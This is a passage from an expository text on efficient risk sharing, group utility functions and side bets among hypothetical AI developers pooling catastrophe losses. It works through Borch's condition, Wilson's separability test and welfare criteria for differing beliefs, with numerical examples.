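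Later theory avoids the problem by pricing a dollar separately in each state. Pressacco (1979), in *Value and Prices in a Reinsurance Market*, describes a market in which companies buy cover that pays only in a particular state, and notes that mild conditions guarantee an equilibrium. By 1985 Borch himself was using a market that could price any payoff, and finding the weights from the companies' budgets.

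Aase proves that an equilibrium in such a market is efficient. If some other division made one member better off and none worse off, the member who gained could not have afforded its new position, or it would have bought it. None of the others' new positions could be cheaper than their old ones, or those members would have spent the savings on something they liked better. The new division would therefore cost more in total than the old one, which is impossible because both divide the same total at the same prices.

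The proof requires that members share one belief, that every possible payoff has a price, that a bundle's price is the sum of its parts' prices, and that each member treats prices as beyond its control. Borch's original market did not meet all of these assumptions. Three developers could hardly treat prices as beyond their control, because each would see its own trades move them. Also, no market sells separate claims on each kind of AI catastrophe. Even for ordinary reinsurance, Aase (2002) concedes in *Perspectives of Risk Sharing* that the competitive model "may be a little demanding in practice". Borch thought it more natural to assume that members negotiate, because risk has no natural unit to price. An analyst of a developer pool should therefore expect to find the side payments in the contract, because market prices will not show them.

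Members can reach an efficient division without a market. Flåm describes a process in which pairs of members are repeatedly picked at random to exchange a small amount of risk. In each state, money moves to whichever of the two values it more. If the trades shrink at a suitable rate, the process converges on an efficient division.

This assumes that members act on their true valuations. *Nash equilibria in optimal reinsurance bargaining* (2020) studies negotiators who can choose how risk-averse to appear. When bargaining benefits everyone, they all end up appearing equally risk-averse, which changes how they split the total gain but not its size. That result concerns risk measures, which describe preferences differently from expected utility, and it would not carry over to A, B and C. If the three developers all claimed the same risk tolerance, the formula would give each of them a third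 of the loss, so C would pay about $6.7 billion of a $20 billion loss before side payments, although its efficient share is $4 billion.

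## How to build the group's utility function when members agree on the probabilities

A sharing rule determines who pays for a loss of any size. But the pool must also decide beforehand how much to spend on preventing losses, and to model that decision the analyst needs a utility function for the whole pool. Such a function always exists when the members agree on the probabilities and keep to one sharing agreement. Whether the same function still works after they change the agreement depends on how each member's risk tolerance changes with its wealth.

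Agreement on probabilities is a strong assumption for AI. Eliashberg and Winkler (1981), in *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making*, describe three situations in which it is reasonable. The odds may be common knowledge, as they are for a group gambling in a casino. The members may pool all their information and work out the odds from that. Or they may know so little that they adopt an outside expert's figure. A mutual whose members reviewed one another's incidents might be in the second situation. The third is less likely, since each developer knows things about its own systems that an outside expert does not.

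### The construction

Fix the member weights kᵢ. For each total x, the pool's utility is the largest weighted sum of the members' utilities that any division of x allows:

V(x) = max Σᵢ kᵢ uᵢ(yᵢ), where the shares yᵢ add up to x.

The division that reaches this maximum is the one that satisfies Borch's condition. Now suppose a joint decision leaves the pool with a total of xₛ in state s. The weighted sum of the members' expected utilities is

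Σᵢ kᵢ Σₛ pₛ uᵢ(yᵢₛ) = Σₛ pₛ Σᵢ kᵢ uᵢ(yᵢₛ) = Σₛ pₛ V(xₛ).

The first step changes the order of addition and moves pₛ outside the sum over members, which is possible because they all use the same pₛ. The result is the expected utility of one decision-maker with the utility function V and the members' common belief. The pool's *group evaluation function*, which Wilson called its evaluation measure, is pₛV(x). It is *separable* because it is the product of a probability that depends only on the state and a utility that depends only on the total.

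Financial economists use the same function. They call the imaginary decision-maker a representative consumer, and knowing its attitude to risk is enough to price every asset in the market. Hara and Kuzmics (2004), in *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, stress that agreement on the probabilities is crucial to reading V as anyone's utility function.

Eliashberg and Winkler call dividing the payoff the group's internal problem and choosing a project its external problem. Computing V settles how to divide every possible total, so the analyst then only has to choose a project. Eliashberg and Winkler combine the members' utilities in a weighted sum because no other method guarantees an efficient choice under uncertainty. Critics object that a weighted sum ignores fairness. For example, if a heavy loss would hurt two equally weighted members equally, the sum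 is the same whether one of them is certain to suffer it or a coin toss decides which one does.

### How much the pool would pay

The pool's risk tolerance follows from the last section's result about the next dollar of loss. The number λ in Borch's condition is what one more dollar adds to the weighted sum, so it equals V′(x). The earlier derivation found that −λ′/λ is one divided by the sum of the members' risk tolerances. Turning this upside down gives

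−V′(x)/V″(x) = the sum of the members' risk tolerances at their current shares.

So A, B and C form a pool with a tolerance of $20 billion. If the pool loses L (in billions of dollars), its utility is −20e^((L + K)/20), where K is the constant defined earlier, which contains the weights. Changing K multiplies the pool's utility by the same positive number in every state. This doesn't change how the pool ranks its options, so the weights have no effect on what it chooses.

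Suppose all three developers put the chance of the flaw at 5% and the flaw would cost $20 billion, so the expected loss is $1 billion. A decision-maker with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of T billion dollars would pay at most T ln(0.95 + 0.05e^(20/T)) billion dollars to remove this risk.

| Who faces the whole loss | Risk tolerance | Most it would pay | Amount above the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
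| The pool | $20 billion | $1.65 billion | $0.65 billion |
| A alone | $10 billion | $2.77 billion | $1.77 billion |
| B alone | $6 billion | $5.13 billion | $4.13 billion |
| C alone | $4 billion | $8.50 billion | $7.50 billion |

The rule of thumb for small risks, which divides the variance by twice the tolerance, would give $475 million for the pool and about $2.4 billion for C in the last column. The figure for C is much too low because the loss is five times C's tolerance. An analyst of catastrophic risk should use the full formula.

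Pooling reduces what the members are willing to spend on prevention. Any of the three developers, facing the whole loss alone, would pay $2 billion for a testing programme that was sure to find the flaw, but the pool would not. If a government with a tolerance of $180 billion joined, the most the pool would pay would fall further, to about $1.05 billion. A regulator who wants more testing therefore can't assume that a pool will pay for it.

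These figures depend on the members' risk tolerances, which are hard to estimate. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, describes a simple test from the decision analyst Ronald Howard. A member's risk tolerance is roughly the sum r at which it would be indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of gaining r or losing half of r. For A, that would be an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $5 billion. One rule of thumb among consultants puts a company's tolerance at about 20% of its market value, but Smith concludes that large companies with reasonably diversified shareholders should have much larger tolerances than such rules suggest. If the true tolerances of A, B and C were ten times as high, the pool would pay only about $50 million above the average loss instead of $650 million.

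The tolerances can be added only if the members share the risk efficiently. Suppose A, B and C each agree to pay a third of any loss because equal shares seem fair. Smith calculates the most each member would want the pool to pay by taking what the member would pay to remove its own share of the risk and dividing by that share, one third. This gives $1.39 billion for A, $1.75 billion for B and $2.33 billion for C, so A would vote against a programme priced at $1.6 billion while B and C would vote for it. If the analyst assumes only that the pool never goes against a unanimous preference, the most the pool would pay could be anywhere between A's figure and C's.

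With the efficient shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the same calculation gives $1.65 billion for all three. Equal shares also waste money, because under them the three developers would together pay $1.82 billion to be rid of the risk, about $175 million more than under the efficient shares.

Rivals may also care about each other's losses. A might accept a larger loss if B's were larger still. Eliashberg and Winkler allow for this by letting each member's utility depend on what every member receives. If each utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each member's payoff, an addition rule still holds, but it uses the whole group's tolerance of risks to A's share instead of A's own tolerance. Such a sum can't express a concern about who ends up ahead, which is the most obvious form of rivalry.

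### When the choice depends on the weights

The weights do matter in the earlier pool with one logarithmic member and one square-root member. Suppose this pool has a sure $100 billion and can launch a product that would leave it with either $225 billion or $36 billion, with equal chances. The gamble is worth a sure $90 billion under logarithmic utility (the square root of 225 × 36) and a sure $110.25 billion under square-root utility (the square of the average of 15 and 6). The pool's valuation lies between the two, and where it falls depends on the sharing agreement.

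| Logarithmic member's part of a sure $100 billion | Pool's risk tolerance | Sure amount the pool thinks as good as the gamble | Pool's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | $200 billion | $110.25 billion | Accept |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $103.1 billion | Accept |
| $65 billion | $135 billion | $100 billion | Indifferent |
| $80 billion | $120 billion | $96.3 billion | Reject |
| Almost everything | $100 billion | $90 billion | Reject |

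For any one row, a single utility function describes everything the pool does. But if the members renegotiate before each decision, the pool might accept the gamble in spring, when the logarithmic member's part is $50 billion, and reject the identical gamble in autumn, when its part is $80 billion. No single utility function can describe both choices, because it would have to rank the gamble both above and below the same $100 billion.

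Amershi and Stoeckenius compare the situation to a planned economy that several dictators could run efficiently, each with a different ranking of projects. An analyst who builds V from one set of weights has chosen one dictator's ranking. The group could have a complete ranking of its own that differs from all of the dictators' rankings.

The range of realistic agreements is often much narrower than the range in the table. If each member brought $50 billion and could refuse to take part, both could gain from the gamble. A division worth a sure $50 billion to the logarithmic member would be worth about $52.7 billion to the other. Every agreement that both would sign is on the accepting side of the line. The analyst therefore only needs to know whether the line falls inside the range of agreements the members might reach.

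### Which pools have one utility function for every agreement

For some pools the weights never matter. When the members share a belief, the following four properties go together, so that a pool with any one of them has them all:

1. Every member belongs to the equal-cautiousness class. Member i's risk tolerance at wealth w is bw + aᵢ, where the slope b is the same for everyone.
2. The pool's utility function ranks projects in the same way whatever the weights.
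3. The pool is unanimous under every efficient sharing rule, meaning that once the members have fixed the rule, they all rank joint decisions alike.
4. Efficiency alone ranks any two projects. However the members divide the worse project, some division of the better one would leave nobody worse off.

Pratt and Zeckhauser credit Wilson with showing how simply pools in the equal-cautiousness class behave. They themselves showed that every other pool lacks this simplicity. Donald Wallace had already reached the central result in an unpublished 1974 Harvard thesis, using an argument they call very long and difficult.

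The first two properties go together because a change of weights moves money between members without changing the total. Moving a dollar from member i to member j changes the pool's risk tolerance by j's cautiousness minus i's. The pool's tolerance therefore stays the same under every division only if all members have the same cautiousness at every level of wealth, which makes that cautiousness a constant, b. The pool's tolerance is then bx plus the sum of the aᵢ, which does not depend on the weights. Risk tolerance at every total determines a utility function, apart from changes that affect no ranking, so V does not depend on the weights either. In the table above, cautiousness is 1 for the logarithmic member and 2 for the square-root member, so each $1 billion moved from the first to the second adds $1 billion to the pool's tolerance.

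Unanimity, meaning that the members rank all projects alike, also requires them to share by fixed percentages after any side payments. Under a fixed sharing rule, an extra dollar for the pool is worth uᵢ′(yᵢ) × yᵢ′(x) to member i, which equals λ × yᵢ′(x)/kᵢ by Borch's condition. The members rank all projects alike only if these values stay in the same proportions to one another at every total. Since λ is the same for everyone and the yᵢ′ add up to one, each yᵢ′ must be constant. Members of the equal-cautiousness class share this way under any weights.

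Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that outside the class, fixed percentages are efficient at most for isolated sets of weights. For example, three developers with identical utility functions and equal weights split everything equally and agree on every decision, whatever the shape of their utility. But if they are outside the class, they stop agreeing on every decision once their bargaining power shifts slightly.

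The fourth property follows from the second. If one project has the higher expected V at every set of weights, it is better for the pool whatever the members' starting point. If the ranking depends on the weights, as it does for the gamble and the sure $100 billion, neither project is better for the pool until the members have decided how to share.

The class is a little wider than the three families Borch listed, because members can measure their wealth from different starting points. Suppose A, B and C need $3 billion, $5 billion and $7 billion to stay in business, and each has logarithmic utility for assets above its minimum. Each member's risk tolerance is its assets minus its minimum, so they are equally cautious. Together they act like one decision-maker with the utility function ln(x − 15), where x is their total assets in billions of dollars. If they have $60 billion between them,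 the group's risk tolerance is $45 billion.

Pools in the class also have simpler contracts because members can share each risk under a separate treaty without losing efficiency, as Pratt and Zeckhauser point out. Three developers could sign one agreement about cyberattacks and another about biological accidents, and use the same percentages in both. Outside the class, the amount a member should pay after a cyberattack would depend on how much the pool had already lost to a biological accident.

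A developer's other business can put it outside the class, because the theorem assumes that members' other assets are certain or that the pool also shares the risks of those assets. Pratt and Zeckhauser give three reasons why a pool would usually leave those risks out, all of which apply to AI developers: members may disagree about one another's prospects, may be able to influence their own, or may hold assets that nobody else can monitor.

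This complication doesn't affect exponential utility, because an independent risk to a member's other assets only multiplies its expected utility by a constant and leaves its tolerance for the pool's risk unchanged. It does affect logarithmic utility. If a logarithmic member's other assets will turn out to be $10 billion or $30 billion, with equal chances, its cautiousness is 1.24 for a small stake in the pool and falls towards 1 as the stake grows. Two logarithmic developers with different business prospects may therefore no longer have the same cautiousness. An analyst who can't observe the members' other risks has a good reason to prefer the exponential model, although constant risk tolerance is an unlikely description of a company whose assets may fall by half.

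### What happens outside the class

A pool outside the class may accept a coin toss between two options even though it would reject either option on its own. The couple choosing a holiday did this because they disliked each other's trips, but a pool can also do it when every member cares only about money.

Suppose the logarithmic member holds $61.3 billion and the square-root member holds $38.8 billion. They refuse the option that would leave them with a sure $100 billion in total, because that is $100 million less than they have now. They also refuse the gamble on $225 billion or $36 billion, because any division of it worth a sure $61.3 billion to the logarithmic member is worth at most about $38.67 billion to the square-root member, which is less than the $38.8 billion that member already holds.

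Yet both would let a coin choose between the two options. If it picks the sure $100 billion, the logarithmic member takes $65 billion and the square-root member takes $35 billion. If it picks the gamble, they divide the outcome so that the logarithmic member's share is worth about $57.88 billion to it and the square-root member's about $42.96 billion. Before the toss, the arrangement is worth about $61.34 billion to the logarithmic member and $38.88 billion to the square-root member, so each is better off than with its present holding. The coin helps because it lets them favour each member under the option that suits it, the sure sum for the logarithmic member and the gamble for the square-root member.

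Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that outside the class such cases exist at almost every starting position, but they may not be important. In the example, the two members gain about $40 million and $80 million in a pool of $100 billion, and only if someone offers them exactly the right pair of options. Pratt and Zeckhauser acknowledge that real preferences and procedures may make such behaviour rare.

For catastrophe modelling, the way a pool's attitude to risk changes as it gets poorer is a bigger concern. The pool's cautiousness is an average of its members' cautiousness, weighted by how much of the next dollar each one bears. Hara and Kuzmics derive how this average moves with the total:

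T″(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ′(x)² Tᵢ″(yᵢ) + (variance of the members' cautiousness)/T(x),

where T is the pool's risk tolerance and the variance uses the same weights as the average. If every member has constant cautiousness, the first term is zero. Any difference between members then makes the pool's cautiousness rise with its wealth. As the total grows, the pool comes to resemble its most cautious member, and as the total shrinks towards the lowest level the members could survive on, it comes to resemble its least cautious.

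The same pool shows this effect under the agreement that gives the logarithmic member $65 billion of a sure $100 billion. *Relative risk aversion*, which is wealth divided by risk tolerance, is always 1 for the logarithmic member and 0.5 for the other. For the pool, it is about 0.67 when the total is $225 billion, 0.74 at $100 billion and 0.84 at $36 billion, so it varies with wealth even though each member's is constant. Someone who estimated the pool's relative risk aversion in a good year and applied it after a catastrophe would overestimate the pool's willingness to take risks.

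Inferring the members' attitudes from the group's is just as unsafe. Hara and Kuzmics cite evidence that the risk tolerance of Italian households rises more and more slowly as they get richer. Because the households also differ from one another, the group's risk tolerance may rise faster and faster. An economist who assumed every household had the group's attitude could wrongly predict that young people invest more in risky assets than equally wealthy older people.

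Some traits carry over from the members to the pool. If every member's risk tolerance rises with its wealth, so does the pool's. Another such trait is what Pratt and Zeckhauser call proper risk aversion, which means that someone who would reject each of two independent gambles would also reject both together. If every member has this trait, so does the pool, provided that the members divide the result of each gamble separately. Pratt and Zeckhauser suspect that the same is true when the members divide the combined result. A computer search found no counterexample, but they could not prove it.

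Pooling can also remove a closely related trait, *standard risk aversion*. Most people cut back on risky investments when they also face a risk they can't insure, such as losing their job. Standard risk aversion guarantees this response whenever the uninsurable risk makes an extra dollar more valuable on average. *Standard Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk Sharing* (Suen, 2018) gives an example of a pool that invests more instead. One member has exponential utility with a risk tolerance of 10, and the other has power utility with a risk tolerance of 2.5 times wealth. Together they have a sure 4.5 and can borrow to invest in an asset that is equally likely to lose 20% or gain 24%.

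Without any other risk, they invest 5.093. Suen then adds an uninsurable risk that will cost them 2, change nothing or bring in 2.6, each with a probability of one third. If they acted alone, the exponential member would not change its investment and the other would reduce it, but together they raise it to 5.105. The increase is only about a quarter of 1%, so a modeller of a developer pool could probably ignore it. The modeller would still be wrong to assume that the pool must become more careful because its members would.

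The effect comes entirely from differences in cautiousness, so it cannot arise in an equal-cautiousness pool whose members have standard risk aversion. Suen also finds that it cannot arise when members differ in cautiousness if each member's risk tolerance rises with wealth but levels off quickly, for example by growing no faster than the square root of wealth. Members with logarithmic utility do not meet this condition, because their risk tolerance grows in proportion to their wealth.

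## What happens when members disagree about the probability of catastrophe

When a pool's members disagree about the probabilities, the pool may have no single utility function and set of probabilities, even if the members keep to one sharing agreement. The reason is that members with different beliefs make side bets. A developer who thinks the flaw unlikely will promise the others money if it exists, in return for money if it does not. These bets change who holds the pool's wealth in each state. If the members also differ in their attitudes to risk, the pool's attitude to risk may differ from state to state.

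### Wilson's test

When members disagree, each one's own probability stays in Borch's condition:

kᵢ fᵢ(s) uᵢ′(yᵢ(x, s)) = μ(x, s).

fᵢ(s) is the probability that member i assigns to state s, and yᵢ(x, s) is what the member receives if the total is x in that state. A member's share now depends on the state as well as the total. As before, μ is the value of one more dollar in that state, so it is the slope of the group evaluation function.

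Wilson showed that a pool acts as one decision-maker under given weights exactly when its group evaluation function μ(x, s) is separable, meaning that it equals the pool's probability for state s times its marginal utility at total x. A pool passes this test if, for every pair of totals, the ratio of a dollar's value at one to its value at the other is the same in every state.

Amershi and Stoeckenius work through one example that passes and one that fails. Suppose two developers, D and E, share a system with a weakness of unknown severity s, somewhere between 0 and 1. D thinks every severity is equally likely, so its probability density is 1. E thinks higher severities are more likely and has the density 2s, so it considers a severity near 0.9 to be 1.8 times as likely as D does.

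If D and E both have logarithmic utility and equal weights, Borch's condition is 1/y_D = 2s/y_E = μ. D therefore receives x/(1 + 2s), E receives 2sx/(1 + 2s), and μ = (1 + 2s)/x. Whatever the severity, a dollar when the total is 6 is worth a third as much as a dollar when the total is 2. The pool can therefore be modelled as one expected-utility maximiser with the utility function 2 ln x and the belief density ½ + s, which is the average of the members' densities.

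Now give E square-root utility instead. The condition becomes 1/y_D = s/√y_E = μ, and solving it gives

μ = 2s²/(√(1 + 4xs²) − 1).

The value of a dollar at a total of 6, relative to its value at a total of 2, is now 0.445 when s = 0.5 and 0.493 when s = 0.9, so the pool fails the test. E has bet on the severe states, so its share of a total of 6 rises from 2.7 when s = 0.5 to 3.8 when s = 0.9. Because E is also more willing to bear risk, the pool's risk tolerance rises from 8.7 to 9.8.

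The pool's apparent belief also shifts with its wealth. Judging from small bets, an observer would infer that a pool with a total wealth of 2 thinks a severity near 0.9 is 1.37 times as likely as one near 0.5. With a total of 6, the ratio would be 1.51. The pool is consistent in that it always maximises the same weighted sum, but it behaves like a person whose enjoyment of money depends on which state has occurred, which Savage's axioms do not allow. An analyst who estimated the pool's belief in good years could not safely use it to predict choices that would leave the pool much poorer.

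### How the members' beliefs combine

A member's influence on the pool's belief depends on how much risk the member carries. Between two neighbouring states, the percentage change in the pool's probability is a weighted average of the percentage changes in the members' probabilities. According to Aase, each member's weight is proportional to the part it bears of the next dollar. That part equals the member's share of the pool's total risk tolerance (see the section on dividing a loss).

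Separability therefore fails if these parts change with the total in a way that tilts the average. In the equal-cautiousness class they never change with the total, so every such pool passes Wilson's test under any weights. If the slope b is above zero and each member's marginal utility takes the form (bw + aᵢ)^(−1/b), the pool's belief in state s is proportional to

[Σᵢ (kᵢ fᵢ(s))^b]^(1/b).

When the slope is 1, as with logarithmic utility, the pool's probability is the average of the members' probabilities, weighted by their member weights. As the slope approaches 0, the pool's probability approaches a geometric mean weighted by risk tolerance. Calculating this mean involves raising each member's probability to the power of that member's share of the pool's risk tolerance, multiplying the results, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

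The choice of slope matters a lot for rare events. Suppose three members with equal weights put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 20%. In the first row below, they also have equal risk tolerances.

| Slope of risk tolerance | Pool's belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (exponential utility) | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.8% |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 8.7% |
| 2 (square-root utility) | 11.5% |

When the slope is higher, meaning that risk tolerance rises faster with wealth, the most alarmed member has more influence. That member has bet on the catastrophe, so it is relatively rich if the catastrophe happens, and its extra wealth then adds more to its risk tolerance and therefore to its influence.

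Only exponential utility makes the pool's belief independent of the weights. Doubling the weight of the member who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% raises a logarithmic pool's belief from 8.7% to 11.5%, but leaves an exponential pool's belief at 4.9%. The exponential pool's belief is a rescaled geometric mean of its members' beliefs, so a larger weight multiplies the result by the same factor in every state, and rescaling removes that factor. Changing the weights moves money between members, which changes their influence unless their risk tolerance is the same at every level of wealth, as it is under exponential utility.

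Members with different beliefs also need exponential utility to agree on projects. A pool can pass Wilson's test even though its members disagree, as D and E show. If both have logarithmic utility, D's utility from a total of x is ln x minus a term that no project can change. D and E therefore each still rank projects by their own beliefs after signing the agreement, rather than by the pool's average belief.

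According to Aase, if members with different beliefs are unanimous under even one efficient sharing rule, all of them must have exponential utility. The three identical developers described earlier agree on every project when their weights are equal. If their beliefs differed, they would no longer agree on every project unless their utility was exponential.

A member's influence on the pool's belief depends on their confidence as well as their risk tolerance. Aase repeats an example of Wilson's in which members with exponential utility disagree about the return on an investment. Each member's belief is a normal distribution, and so is the pool's. Suppose two equally risk-tolerant members estimate the damage from an accident. One expects $10 billion with a standard deviation of $1 billion, and the other expects $20 billion with a standard deviation of $2 billion. The pool acts as if it expected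 $12 billion, because the member with the narrower distribution has four times as much influence on the mean.

### The three developers with different beliefs

Suppose A, B and C, with exponential utility and risk tolerances of $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion as before, now put the chance of the flaw at 1%, 5% and 20%. The geometric mean is

0.01^0.5 × 0.05^0.3 × 0.20^0.2 = 0.0295

for the state with the flaw, and 0.99^0.5 × 0.95^0.3 × 0.80^0.2 = 0.9370 for the state without it. Rescaling these so that they add up to one gives a pooled belief of about 3.05%. If the analyst had instead averaged the three probabilities using the members' shares of the loss (50%, 30% and 20%), the answer would have been 6%.

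With a 3.05% probability of catastrophe and a risk tolerance of $20 billion, the pool would pay at most 20 ln(0.9695 + 0.0305e) billion dollars, or about $1.02 billion, to remove the $20 billion loss. Using the average probability of 6% instead would give a limit of $1.96 billion.

To find the side bets, write g(s) for the geometric mean before rescaling. Solving Borch's condition as before, member i's payment in state s is

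zᵢ = (Tᵢ/20) L + Tᵢ ln(g(s)/fᵢ(s)) + a fixed payment.

The middle term is the side bet. It does not depend on the size of the loss, and the three members' side bets add up to zero in each state. The table below leaves out the fixed payments, which depend on the weights.

| Member | Own probability | Share of a $20 billion loss | Side bet if the flaw exists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | Pays $10 billion | Pays $10.8 billion | Pays $20.8 billion |
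| B | 5% | Pays $6 billion | Receives $3.2 billion | Pays $2.8 billion |
| C | 20% | Pays $4 billion | Receives $7.7 billion | Receives $3.7 billion |

A pays more than the whole loss, and C makes money from the catastrophe. If the flaw does not exist, the payments are smaller and go the other way, with C paying about $630 million, of which A receives $550 million and B $80 million. A's bet therefore leaves it about $11.4 billion better off if the flaw does not exist than if it does.

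At competitive prices, a dollar payable only if the flaw exists would cost about 7.9 cents. A would collect roughly $900 million for its side of the bet and expect to pay out $114 million on average. C would pay about $650 million for its side and expect to receive $1.66 billion on average.

The bets lead the members to agree on the most the pool should pay for testing. If they shared losses 50%, 30% and 20% without betting, A would want the pool to pay at most $340 million for a programme sure to find the flaw, B at most $1.65 billion, and C at most $5.9 billion. With the bets, all three set the limit at $1.02 billion.

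This happens because each member's own probability cancels out. A adds up f_A(s) × e^(z_A/10) over the two states and prefers the project with the lower total. Its bet multiplies the exponential term by g(s)/f_A(s), which leaves g(s) × e^(L/20) times a constant. The same substitution gives B and C the same expression, so all three rank projects by the pooled belief. In the state with the flaw, A's bet makes a dollar 2.95 times as valuable to A, while B's and C's bets make it 0.59 and 0.148 times as valuable to them. Multiplying each figure by that member's own probability (1%, 5% and 20%) gives about 0.0295 in every case.

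A still thinks the chance of the flaw is 1%, but it has so much money at stake if the flaw exists that it supports spending far more on tests than it otherwise would. A regulator who saw the three developers vote unanimously for a $1 billion programme could not infer that they agreed about the danger.

The bets depend on whether the flaw exists, not on whether it causes damage, so they would still be due if the testing programme found the flaw in time to prevent any loss. They might be hard to spot in a contract. If the pool never tested, a $20 billion loss would occur exactly when the flaw existed, so the contract could just list what each member owed after such a loss. A reader might then see A's large payment as a sign of high risk tolerance, although it partly reflects A's optimism.

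A single optimist can have a large effect on the pool. If A put the chance at 0.01% instead of 1%, the pool's belief would fall to 0.31% and the most it would pay for testing would fall to about $107 million. A's side bet would rise to about $34 billion. If A were certain that there was no flaw, no efficient division would exist, because A would always be willing to promise more money in a state it considered impossible.

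A very risk-tolerant member can similarly dominate the pool's belief. If a government with a risk tolerance of $180 billion joined and put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, it would account for 90% of the weighting, and the pool would act as if the chance were about 1.1%. If exactly one member is risk-neutral, the pool adopts that member's belief. A government backstop could therefore change how much the pool spends on prevention through the government's probability estimate as well as its money.

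### The 1983 correction

Every pool in the equal-cautiousness class shares linearly, meaning that in each state a member receives a fixed fraction of the total plus a fixed sum. Wilson's main result for members with different beliefs stated that a pool passes the separability test if and only if it shares linearly. Amershi and Stoeckenius showed that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary.

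Their counterexample adds a third member, F, to the pair D and E, who now each have the utility function ½ ln y. The densities of D and E are still 1 and 2s. With equal weights, the pair acts like one member with logarithmic utility and the belief ½ + s. F has the same belief but the utility function 2√y.

If D and E together receive t, Borch's condition requires (½ + s)/t = (½ + s)/√y_F, so F receives t² and the total is x = t + t². The belief ½ + s cancels, so the split between F and the pair depends only on the total.

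| Total | D and E together | F | F's fraction of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | One half |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | Two thirds |
| 12 | 3 | 9 | Three quarters |

D gets the fraction 1/(1 + 2s) of the pair's money and E gets the rest. Sharing is not linear, since F's fraction grows with the total. Yet the value of an extra dollar to the pool is (½ + s)/t, and t depends only on the total, so the pool passes Wilson's test with the belief ½ + s.

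This follows from the rule about influence. As the total grows, F bears more of each extra dollar and the pair bears less, so influence shifts from the pair to F. The average does not change, because F's belief is the same as the pair's combined belief.

When a pool has only two members and their beliefs differ, no third member can offset such a shift, so the pool's belief changes with the total if the part each member bears does. Wilson's result is therefore correct for pools of two. Amershi and Stoeckenius also show that sharing must be linear if the pool is to be modelled as one expected-utility maximiser whatever its members believe, because a pool like that of D, E and F depends on one particular combination of beliefs.

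The match in the counterexample is fragile. If D's weight rises to twice E's, the pair's belief becomes (2 + 2s)/3 while F's remains ½ + s, so the pool fails the test. An analyst who finds that members disagree and share losses non-linearly should expect the pool to fail unless there is a specific reason for the beliefs to match.

One plausible reason is that a newcomer adopts the pool's estimate. Suppose A, B and C publish their pooled belief of 3.05%, and an insurer with no information of its own accepts it and joins. The pool can then be modelled as one expected-utility maximiser, whatever the shape of the insurer's utility function. Since A, B and C have exponential utility, they can also renegotiate their fixed payments without changing the estimate the insurer relied on.

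The order in which members join can matter too. Amershi and Stoeckenius imagine a group recruiting new members with a prospectus that states its joint utility and joint belief. D and E could write one for F. But E and F could not write one for D, because their beliefs and cautiousness differ and they do not act as one decision-maker. D would have to know the utility and belief of each before it could negotiate, although all three would pass the test once D had joined. Sharing must be linear if members are to join in any order and each subgroup is to be able to present itself as a single decision-maker.

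### Whether the bets make anyone better off

This assumes that a side bet is an improvement if each member expects to gain from it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that such gains are less compelling than gains from differences in taste. If two people each prefer the other's fruit, both are better off after swapping. But suppose Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel a year from now, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and they bet a dollar on it. Both expect to gain, but they can't both be right about the probability.

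Gilboa and colleagues accept some trades between people who disagree. In another of their examples, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but cannot bear the risk of losing $1 million. Barry thinks the chance is 30% but is indifferent to risk, so he puts up the money in return for half of the $10 million profit the start-up would make if it succeeded. Both would still want the deal if they both believed Agnes's figure.

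They therefore count a new division as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it by their own beliefs and there is also some single belief under which they would all prefer it. A, B and C's side bets fail the second condition when compared with sharing losses 50%, 30% and 20% without betting. That division is efficient under any common belief, so no common belief could make all three prefer to add the bets.

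The cost can be large. By their own beliefs, the bets reduce the total the three would pay to be rid of their positions from $1.85 billion to about $340 million. If the correct probability were 5% and all three accepted it, the total would be $1.65 billion without the bets and $3.23 billion with them. The bets concentrate the risk on A, the developer that least expects the catastrophe. A takes on more than the whole loss only because it thinks the loss so unlikely, and the pool will depend most on A if the catastrophe happens.

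The test gives a different answer when applied to a whole agreement. Suppose that only C uses the flawed software and would lose $20 billion without a pool, as in the earlier bargaining example, and that the members trade at competitive prices. The resulting agreement combines insurance for C with the same bets. C needs the insurance so badly that the agreement passes the test, since all three members would prefer it to having no pool if they put the chance of catastrophe anywhere between about 0.4% and 2.5%. Anyone who wants to keep bets out of a pool therefore has to examine them separately from the insurance.

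*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter requirement, that every member must prefer the change under every member's belief. C's agreement fails because A would refuse it if the chance were 5%. An ordinary agreement to share the loss 50%, 30% and 20% would also fail. A and B would together need at least $4.7 billion in fees to take 80% of C's loss if the chance were 20%, but C would pay no more than about $3.6 billion if it were 1%. Only a smaller amount of cover could pass. The requirement could block a lot of useful insurance when opinions about a risk differ this widely.

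*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) offers another way to avoid deciding whose belief is right. A division is belief-neutral efficient if it is efficient under every weighted average of the members' beliefs, and belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under every one. In the running example, sharing 50%, 30% and 20% without bets is belief-neutral efficient, and adding the bets makes it belief-neutral inefficient. The criterion does not rank divisions that are efficient under some averages but not others.

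Slides from 2012 by Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bet about a pillow. Joe Stiglitz is 90% sure that the filling is natural, Bob Wilson is 90% sure that it is artificial, and they bet $100. Settling the bet means cutting the pillow open and sharing the $50 cost of a new one. Each expects to gain $55 on average, but together they are certain to lose $50. Developers who bet on whether software has a hidden flaw would similarly have to pay for lawyers, collateral and investigations, and none of that money would make the software safer.

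The best defence of the bets comes from one reading of Savage, in which a probability is only part of a mathematical description of someone's choices. On that reading a belief can't be mistaken, any more than a taste for apples can, and A's willingness to bet against the flaw is as good a reason for trade as any other preference. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent. They also accept that their test would be pointless if probabilities were objective quantities that all rational people could measure, since those people would then agree.

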